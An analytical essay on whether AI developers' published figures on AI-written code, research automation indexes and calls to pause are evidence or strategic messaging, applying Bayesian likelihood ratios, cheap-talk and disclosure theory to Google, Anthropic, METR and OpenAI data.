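# Whether AI developers' statements about automation and pausing are evidence or strategic messaging

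## How a statement from an interested party can be evidence

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models are also the main source of public information about them. They publish figures on how much of their own programming and research AI now does, describe the dangers of their models, and propose rules for how fast the field should move. They also sell access to the models, raise money from investors, and argue with governments about regulation. Outsiders therefore depend on an interested party for much of what they know, and need a way to decide how much its statements should change their beliefs.

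In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The two statements could be a warning from people who have seen the evidence, or they could be advertising, since investors may like a product so powerful that its maker is worried about it. Anthropic had already combined the two themes in a single paper in June. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the paper gave that figure and called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development.

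Disputes over such statements tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the claim is accurate, and why the speaker made it now. An engineer who feels twice as productive with an AI assistant may report this in good faith and be wrong, because she has never timed herself without it. A finance director may hold back an accurate figure until the week before a meeting with investors. Evidence that a company gained from the timing of a claim, or that its executives believe it, therefore does not settle whether the claim is accurate.

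The June paper also mixed kinds of statement that need different treatment. The share of code is a measurement, which someone with access to the company's records could confirm. Anthropic also made three forecasts, as The Decoder reported, which nobody can check yet: the trend stalls, AI makes small companies as productive as huge ones while humans keep control of the direction, or AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement). The call for a way to pause is a proposal, so it is neither true nor false, but a listener can ask whether the company means it.

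### The likelihood ratio

A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same statement if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new information, the ratio multiplies the odds that the listener gave the claim beforehand:

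odds after = odds before × (probability of the statement if true ÷ probability of the statement if false)

An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of an announcement as evidence depends on the probability that it would be made if it were false. An outsider thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that AI has doubled a laboratory's pace of research. She thinks the laboratory would announce a doubling with probability 0.9 if it had happened and 0.6 if it had not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so an announcement raises her odds to 1 to 2 and her belief to 33%. If an outside body checked such announcements, and this cut the 0.6 to 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the same announcement would raise her odds to 3 to 1 and her belief to 75%. If the laboratory announced nothing, her belief would fall to about 8% without the check and about 4% with it.

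The 0.6 probability of an announcement without a doubling can be high for reasons other than lying. A laboratory might announce a doubling that had not happened because its staff misjudged their own speed, or because it chose a generous definition of "pace". A statement from an honest company that measures its pace poorly can have the same likelihood ratio as one from a dishonest company that measures it well, so evidence that a company is sincere supports its claim less than people expect.

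Repeated announcements also add less evidence than they seem to. If five announcements, each with a ratio of 1.5, were independent, they would raise the outsider's estimate from 25% to about 72%. But announcements from one company usually share a definition, a method and a motive, so if the first is wrong, the others are probably wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the first announcement made the fifth certain, the fifth adds no evidence.

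Two people can agree on a statement's likelihood ratio while starting from very different opinions. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom formalised this for an unknown quantity, such as a product's quality. He called one piece of news more favourable than another if it leads every listener who was at all uncertain to a higher estimate of the quantity, whatever he believed before. He proved that this holds exactly when the first piece of news has the larger likelihood ratio for every pair of values, where the ratio is the probability of the news given the higher value divided by its probability given the lower one. News that is equally probable whatever the truth is neutral, and should not change any listener's opinion. A sceptic who calls a company's statement "just marketing" is in effect claiming that it is neutral. That is a strong claim, and it needs an argument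 about what the company would have said if the truth were different.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. In the founding model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. They also found, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two parties' interests are closer.

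Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea through a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. In their simplest case, Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and find it stressful if she were less able, so she has no reason to lie about her ability and Rayco can believe her. In the next case, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. Rayco then learns nothing from her claim to be able, since she would make it either way. The case closest to Crawford and Sobel's lies in between: Sally would like Rayco to think her somewhat more able than she is, but she does not want to talk herself into work that she cannot do. If Rayco subtracted the amount she exaggerates, she would add it back, so Rayco cannot rely on exact claims. It can still rely on rough ones in some cases, because when it will believe only one of a few broad claims about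 her ability, the next available exaggeration may be too large to tempt her.

How rough they must be is a matter of arithmetic in a version that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, works through. The truth θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an estimate as close as possible to θ, and the speaker wants that estimate to be θ + b, where b is the speaker's bias. The boundaries of the intervals must then satisfy

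θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Suppose θ is the share of a laboratory's research that AI does, and the laboratory wants outsiders to believe a figure ten percentage points too high, so b = 0.1 (these numbers are invented too). The formula then allows only two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which listeners interpret as the midpoints, 15% and 65%. A laboratory at exactly 30% would like them to believe 40%, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If a laboratory announces 47%, a rational listener learns only that the truth is above 30%. If the bias reaches 25 points, the listener learns nothing. The low message covers a narrower range than the high one, so a speaker with an upward bias gives more precise information when reporting a low figure.

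Wolitzky also describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about speakers who want the same thing whatever the truth is. A seller with two goods gains nothing by praising both, but he has no motive to lie about which is better. In their example, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that wants to look advanced at everything may be believable when it says its model is better at programming than at biology. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since a slight preference for selling one good over the other might decide what the seller says.

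These models assume that people lie whenever it benefits them, which is probably too harsh. Farrell and Rabin point to bargaining experiments in which people who could talk to each other did better than theory allows, and they infer that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. In their view, cheap talk is sometimes credible but doesn't reliably lead people to good outcomes. They observe that listeners in practice start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

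### Signals that cost something

When statements are weak evidence, a costly action may still be informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes two kinds of workers, one producing 1 unit and the other 2, whom an employer cannot tell apart. Both can buy education, which has no effect on output in the model. An amount y of education costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker will not buy y* if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive worker will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 meets both conditions, so education then separates the two groups perfectly.

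The signal separates the two groups because it costs them different amounts. Spence noted that if education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the degree. People who cite a company's sacrifices as proof of its sincerity often miss this condition. When a developer delays a profitable model and says it is dangerous, the delay supports the claim if waiting would have cost more for a developer whose model was safe. There is some reason to think it would, because the maker of a dangerous model avoids accidents and lawsuits by waiting, while the maker of a safe one only loses sales. But a delay also costs little for a developer that is short of computing power or whose model is unfinished, so an outsider has to rule out those explanations before treating the delay as a signal of danger.

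Reputation can also give a speaker some reason to be accurate. Spence chose job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, and he remarked that a more regular speaker might invest in one. AI developers make statements every week and want to be believed in the future, which gives them a reason to be careful now, but only if someone eventually finds out which of their statements were false.

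An admission, or statement against interest, harms the speaker, so the speaker is less likely to have invented it. Wolitzky makes a related point formally. When everyone knows that a speaker is biased toward overstating a value, it seems natural to believe the speaker who admits that the value is as low as it can be. Few speakers would make such a statement if it were false, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is small.

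This is hard to apply to AI developers because it is hard to establish that a statement is against their interest. A regulator hears "Our model could help someone to attack a computer network" as a confession, but a customer who wants to find the weak points in its own network hears a feature, and an investor hears evidence that the company leads the field. Quartz, for instance, read Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as both a warning and "a positioning statement". An admission deserves extra weight only if the audience that matters most to the speaker at the time will hold it against them.

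### What silence reveals

Cheap talk is one of two standard settings for this kind of theory. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the other, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. This approach goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and by Milgrom. It suits audited accounts, or a test score that anyone can reproduce.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product. He may report them exactly, vaguely or not at all, but whatever he reports must be true. The buyer purchases more the better he thinks the product is. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters. Buyers never underestimate the product, because the salesman could always correct them by showing his data. Buyers who understand his strategy are also right on average, and with no underestimates to offset overestimates, they must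 always be right.

The buyer practises what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. The seller of the best product therefore has every reason to publish its result. Once he does, the seller of the second best must publish too or have buyers assume his product is worse, and so on down. Buyers are equally skeptical of vague reports, so one who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it does not exceed it by much. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he has seen. It is reasonable to read a product launch this way when it reports six test scores and the company has probably run thirty tests.

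The argument also requires that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", an assumption Milgrom stated openly. He suggested that the amount of data could instead be random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue that case. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the closely related problem of why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. His explanation is that investors do not know whether a manager has any private information, so a manager with bad news can stay quiet and pass for one with no news.

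A company can hide a bad result more easily when outsiders are unsure whether it has a result to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's true result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so an outsider who knows nothing expects 50. If outsiders are sure the company has measured it, the skeptical argument applies in full and companies disclose every result. If they think there is a 90% chance that it has, companies with results below about 24 keep quiet, and outsiders rate a silent company at about 24. If they think the chance is only 50%, companies with results below about 41 keep quiet, and silence lowers outsiders' estimate only from 50 to about 41. Later theory keeps this pattern. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), the manager releases only news that is good enough. Companies may also choose when to release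 a result. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to publish one item must also consider that another may arrive later.

AI developers are closer to Dye's managers than to Milgrom's salesman, because outsiders cannot tell what evidence they hold. Anthropic's June paper, *When AI builds itself*, argues that public tests of AI models cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. That is a fair point about the tests, but outsiders cannot see what other evidence those companies have. They do not know whether a developer has run a controlled trial of uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up its staff or the organisation as a whole. Nor do they know whether a trial gave a disappointing result, or a good one that the company withheld from competitors. A developer could remove much of this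 doubt by naming a measure in advance and promising to publish it on fixed dates, because a missing figure would then be bad news.

### Incentives in both directions

AI companies gain from making large claims about their technology, and critics often assume that their bias always runs toward exaggeration. Investors pay more for a company whose technology seems about to transform the economy, customers choose the model they believe is most capable, and researchers like to work where the most advanced systems are. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) begins its review of the theory with a similar case, a company's first sale of shares, where the officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An outsider can rely on the audited statement far more than on the demonstration, even though the same officers present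 both.

Developers benefit from making smaller claims to other audiences. A government may attach legal duties to models above a certain level of capability. In a lawsuit over an accident, the company's own written statement that it knew of the danger would help the other side. Developers have also adopted safety policies that commit them to expensive precautions once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties stronger safeguards to levels of capability, so a finding that a model has reached the next level brings expense and perhaps delay. "Below the threshold" is therefore the convenient answer in a safety report and the one to discount there, although the opposite answer is more convenient in a sales presentation.

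Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the statement that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies to argue that political institutions move too slowly. In a pitch to investors, the same statement would support a high share price. A company may even want regulation if it can bear the cost more easily than its rivals can. An outsider therefore has to work out which way each statement is biased for each audience. Public statements make this a little easier, because a company cannot give investors and regulators different figures if both groups read the same page. When the company speaks to them separately, comparing the two accounts is one of the easier checks an outsider can run.

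### Four questions for each case

For each claim, an outsider can roughly estimate the likelihood ratio by asking who defined the measure, who took the measurement, whether an outsider could repeat it, and what the developer would lose by making a false statement.

The definition of a measure comes first because a company that can choose among many measures can find a flattering one without reporting a false number. "Share of code" may count lines, files or finished changes, and work that AI "leads" may still involve a good deal of human supervision. The company loses this freedom if an outside body fixes the definition before anyone sees the results. Who took the measurement also matters, even when everyone is honest, because people who judge their own productivity or score their own system's output tend to err in a particular direction.

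The consequences of a false statement depend on where it appears. A false remark in an interview may carry no penalty. A false figure in a company's filing with the securities regulator can bring legal liability, and a false figure about a product that thousands of customers use every day will soon embarrass the company. Spence's condition holds only if the speaker bears the consequences and they are worse when the claim is false than when it is true.

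The ratio usually depends most on whether an outsider could repeat the measurement, as with the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 in the example. Anyone who can use a model can test many claims about what it does. Claims about how a model has affected the pace of work at the company that built it are harder to test, because an outsider would need the company's records, and a controlled trial would also require its staff to work without the model for a time.

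## The share of code written by AI

Google and Anthropic have each published figures for how much of their own code AI writes, and both companies' figures have risen steeply. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reported the figure when critics were accusing technology companies of using earnings calls to exaggerate what their AI spending had achieved. The share reached 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. On 22 April 2026 Pichai gave a figure of 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026).

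Anthropic's share started lower and rose faster. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase.

Both companies sell AI programming tools, and a high figure helps advertise them. Pichai announced the 75% figure at a conference for Google's cloud customers, while describing Google as "customer zero" for its own technology.

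### What the percentages count

The clearest definition from Google concerns code completion, a tool that suggests the next few characters or lines as a programmer types. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* gives it as

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

The formula leaves out text that programmers copy and paste. If a programmer types 300 characters, accepts 100 from the AI and pastes 600 from another file, the share is 25%, although the AI supplied only 10% of what she added. The formula also counts a suggestion that she accepts and deletes a minute later.

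This definition suits autocomplete. By 2026 Google's engineers were also using agents, AI systems that carry out a whole programming task on their own, and Pichai did not explain how Google handled the agents' work when calculating the 75%. He described the code only as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Outsiders cannot tell whether Google counts characters, lines or finished changes, or whether it kept the same measure between 2024 and 2026. A change of measure could account for part of the rise.

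Anthropic's definition is more precise. The company counts lines merged into production code and calculates the share it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic explains in a footnote why some reports, including The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, give a higher number. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because the other 20% includes some of Claude's lines that its system fails to recognise, as well as lines that other software generated automatically.

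The AI share of the same work can vary widely with the definition used. In a hypothetical week, a programmer types 200 lines and accepts 100 lines of autocomplete. An agent writes another 300 lines that she merges with her own, and 1,400 lines of scripts that she runs once and discards. If all the lines are equally long, the AI share is 33% by Google's completion formula, 67% of merged lines, and 90% of everything written. The published figures don't show whether AI does more of the programming at Anthropic than at Google.

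Other companies' figures are even harder to interpret. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, but it is unclear how he chose them. Meta has set its engineers formal targets for using AI, which can raise the share of AI-written code even where the tool is of little help.

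The share of code written by AI does not measure how closely people check it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* put more weight on Google's statement that engineers reviewed and accepted the code than on the 25% figure. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Engineers also review code, and the company says this has become a bottleneck, but it does not say how many changes a person reads.

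In public software projects, approval of a change doesn't always mean that someone else checked it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that people made together with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analysed public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, found higher rates of review. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI accounted for it.

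### The forecast of 90%

Amodei made his best-known forecast about code on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said programming was not far from a world where AI was writing "90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". People who repeat this last prediction often drop the "may". He also expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do, and thought they would be more productive as long as AI could not do that part.

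The forecast's window closed on 10 September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was far off. In February 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share at about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. The Next Web gave 4.5% of public commits in June. Both numbers cover a single tool. The 224-organisation analysis covered several and found traces of them in 17% of proposed changes by the end of the period it studied. AI use often leaves no trace, so the true shares are higher, but reaching 90% would take an enormous amount of hidden use.

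The forecast can be read more charitably as applying only to Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed that version a little over seven months after Amodei made the forecast. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines of code and around 90% on a minority of teams. Its estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders cannot check that either. Amodei had by then told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Journalists reported this first answer, but when Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei replied that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

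Redwood concluded that the forecast had probably failed, and guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months instead. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged lines of code. Its system misses some AI-written lines, so the true share may have been close to 90% by then. Amodei was at least several months too early, even for his own company, but he was right that AI would soon write most of its code. His twelve-month statement is harder to grade because it used the word "may". If it referred to merged code at Anthropic, it had not come true two months after the twelve months ended.

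Redwood Research also concluded that Amodei's unscripted remarks deserve little trust when no official figure supports them, and asked Anthropic to publish a figure and define it. Anthropic's 2026 paper largely does so, giving the unit and date and noting gaps in attribution. An employee who knew the figure was wrong could dispute a specific claim, which is harder to do with an offhand "90%" that might cover only some teams or include scripts.

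### From a share of code to a gain in speed

The same AI share of code can accompany different changes in output. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 80% of her code. Her output is unchanged if she writes 20 lines and the AI writes 80, but it has risen fivefold if she still writes 100 and the AI adds 400. Google once reported both that AI was helping to generate 30% of its new code and that, by the company's estimate, AI had raised engineering velocity by 10%.

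Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The paper's introduction instead compares output with 2021–2025, which includes a year when output was already rising.) If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. That seems high, because Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code rather than typing it. A good part of the remainder is probably AI-written too, as Anthropic's footnote suggests.

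Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, a batch of more than 800 fixes reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but the company would not have had an engineer spend four years on them, so they did not save it that much time.

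Even if the eightfold gain in coding were real, research would speed up by much less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job becomes faster. If that part took a fraction p of the original time and becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time, then 40 of every 100 hours go on coding and 60 on other work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Making coding 8 times faster cuts the 40 hours to 5, so the same work takes 65 hours and the researcher works 1.54 times as fast. Coding then takes less than 8% of her time, so making it instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 1.67. If checking the AI's code adds 10 hours of review to the 65, the speedup falls to 1.33.

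The result depends heavily on the assumed 40%:

| Share of original time that AI speeds up | That part 4 times faster | 8 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Anthropic's staff believe their gains are larger than most of these figures suggest. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would without any AI. The question asked about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, so it should have excluded work like the 800 fixes.

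If AI sped up only coding, an eightfold gain there would produce a fourfold gain overall only if coding had taken about 86% of their time. AI may have sped up other tasks too, and Anthropic describes Claude running experiments and diagnosing failures. But under Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends a quarter of her time on things that AI does not speed up cannot become more than four times faster, even if everything else takes no time. The median answer therefore implies that AI has sped up nearly everything these people do.

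Using Amdahl's law in this way assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A researcher who can now code much faster may switch to projects that need a lot of code and little else, which could make her more productive than the formula predicts. But gains for individual researchers do not necessarily become gains for the company. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue, and it also uses Amdahl's law to explain why human review of code is slowing work down. The company expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than its staff estimated, and cites METR's research on how developers overestimate such gains.

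### What outsiders have measured

METR ran its first trial of AI programming tools between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer describes current tools. The misjudgement is still relevant to Anthropic's poll because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

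METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and METR called the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they would not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. A similar trial inside an AI company would face the same problem.

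METR has also used surveys. In one published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Anthropic's median estimate for the same month was a factor of four, but Anthropic had asked about the amount of output rather than its value, and its researchers had a newer model than most people could use.

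A study of one ordinary company comes closer to testing what a high share of AI-written code means. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they each merged per month. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Over roughly the last year of the study period, the average number of pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

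Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave an average gain from adoption of only about 14% to 18%, but they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

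The study by He and colleagues found that the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, although developers may keep code that is hard to maintain.

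The firm placed no limits on its developers' use of AI, and the researchers regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Anthropic might still do better, since its staff build the models and get to use them first. But a company can evidently have AI write about 90% of its changes and still see its productivity rise much less than fourfold.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied both the code developers write and the software that reaches users. They combined GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but only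 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

In the same study, adopting agents that work alongside the programmer, such as Claude Code, raised lines of code by 741%, to 8.4 times the earlier level, while releases rose by 20%. The increase in lines of code is close to the eightfold rise at Anthropic.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for that work, so more code brings little benefit unless people can also do more of the human work. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. Their data do not cover software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of what an AI laboratory's researchers write, and a count of releases doesn't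 measure how much each one contains. The gain from an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic could therefore be more than 20%, but it could also be much less than fourfold.

The code shares are good evidence for the narrower claim that AI now writes code good enough for professional engineers to put into products. Otherwise, a company that merged so much of it would soon have failures that its customers noticed. The firm that He and colleagues studied, whose main business is not selling coding models, went through much the same change. The shares are almost no evidence that AI has made research several times faster. The likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1, because a laboratory that had become 1.5 times faster could report an 80% share about as easily as one that had become 4 times faster.

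## Indexes of how much AI research is done by AI

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of how much their AI systems do across AI research as a whole, not just in writing code. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, empirical information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

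### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced its index of research and development (R&D) on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company used its own models to rate how far AI had automated the work recorded in Slack messages and other internal documents. The index gives the share of work at each level of automation.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in an AI company's research and scored each from 0 to 5 for how much it thought current AI systems automated the task. It compiled the list from published literature and brainstorming, and called it a first attempt.

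Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels behind Anthropic's figures. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, decides what to do, and then develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement.

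Suppose a training job keeps crashing. At AL0, an engineer reads the logs and repairs the job herself. At AL3, she tells Claude which errors to look for, picks the explanation to test and asks for a particular fix. At AL5, Claude notices the crashes and repairs the job before she knows about them. A case from Anthropic's June paper seems to fit AL4. An engineer pointed Claude at a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and gave it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally need two to three days.

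Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in five months. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least another 64%. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

The 26% figure is not Claude's share of the labour, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude does much of the work on which it collaborates. The index also doesn't measure speed. A researcher who hands over a whole task and then spends a day checking the result has moved the task to AL4, but may not have finished any sooner.

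The result also depends on how much each task counts. For example, a project might have eight one-day tasks, four of them led by Claude, and two six-day planning tasks done by people. Claude leads 40% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 20% of the time the project would take without AI. If the index counted the hours people spend now, the four tasks would count for even less, because they no longer take a person a whole day.

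### How a threshold turns gradual change into a jump

A rise from 1% to 26% in half a year looks like a sudden change in what Claude can do, but steady progress could produce it. Suppose that every piece of work has an exact degree of automation, such as 2.7 or 3.4, and that the rater rounds it to the nearest level. Work then counts as "leads" from 3.5 upward. Suppose too that the exact values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, and that their average, μ, rises by the same amount every month. The share of work at AL4 or above is

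share = 1 − Φ((3.5 − μ) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An average of 2.34 in February and 3.18 in August reproduces the rise from 1% to 26%. It also puts 91% of August's work at AL3 or above, which matches what Anthropic reported. Continuing at the same rate gives:

| Month | Average level | Share at "leads" or above |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.34 | 1% |
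| April | 2.62 | 4% |
| June | 2.90 | 11% |
| August | 3.18 | 26% |
| October | 3.46 | 47% |
| December | 3.74 | 68% |
| February 2027 | 4.02 | 85% |

The average rises by 0.28 of a level every two months throughout the table, while the share gains 3 points between February and April 2026 and 21 points between August and October. The later figures are not a forecast, and the work at Anthropic may follow a very different curve. But if Anthropic reports 47%, newspapers will probably describe an acceleration, though the figure alone would not be evidence of one.

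The threshold also makes the index sensitive to how strict the rater is. In the same example, a rater a quarter of a level stricter would have put the August figure at 13%, and one a quarter of a level more generous would have put it at 44%. Anthropic's raters are versions of the system they are rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but the bias may not be constant, since the records may change as agents write more of them.

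Anthropic borrowed the scale from an outside body, so it had less freedom to invent a flattering one. It also plans to publish the figures regularly and to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them. In the same post, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. It called this figure conservative because it had counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Still, a company that wanted only to advertise would probably have left out such an unflattering figure.

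### OpenAI's automated research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces OpenAI's goal of building an intern-level research assistant to October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly predicted one by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal.

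OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition, took the measurements and decided that they met it. Setting a date in advance made the claim riskier than a claim made without a prior target. But the definition sets no required success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have, so OpenAI had considerable room to decide that it had met the target.

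The most relevant evidence is OpenAI's study of tasks its researchers gave to agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. It also found that, over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours.

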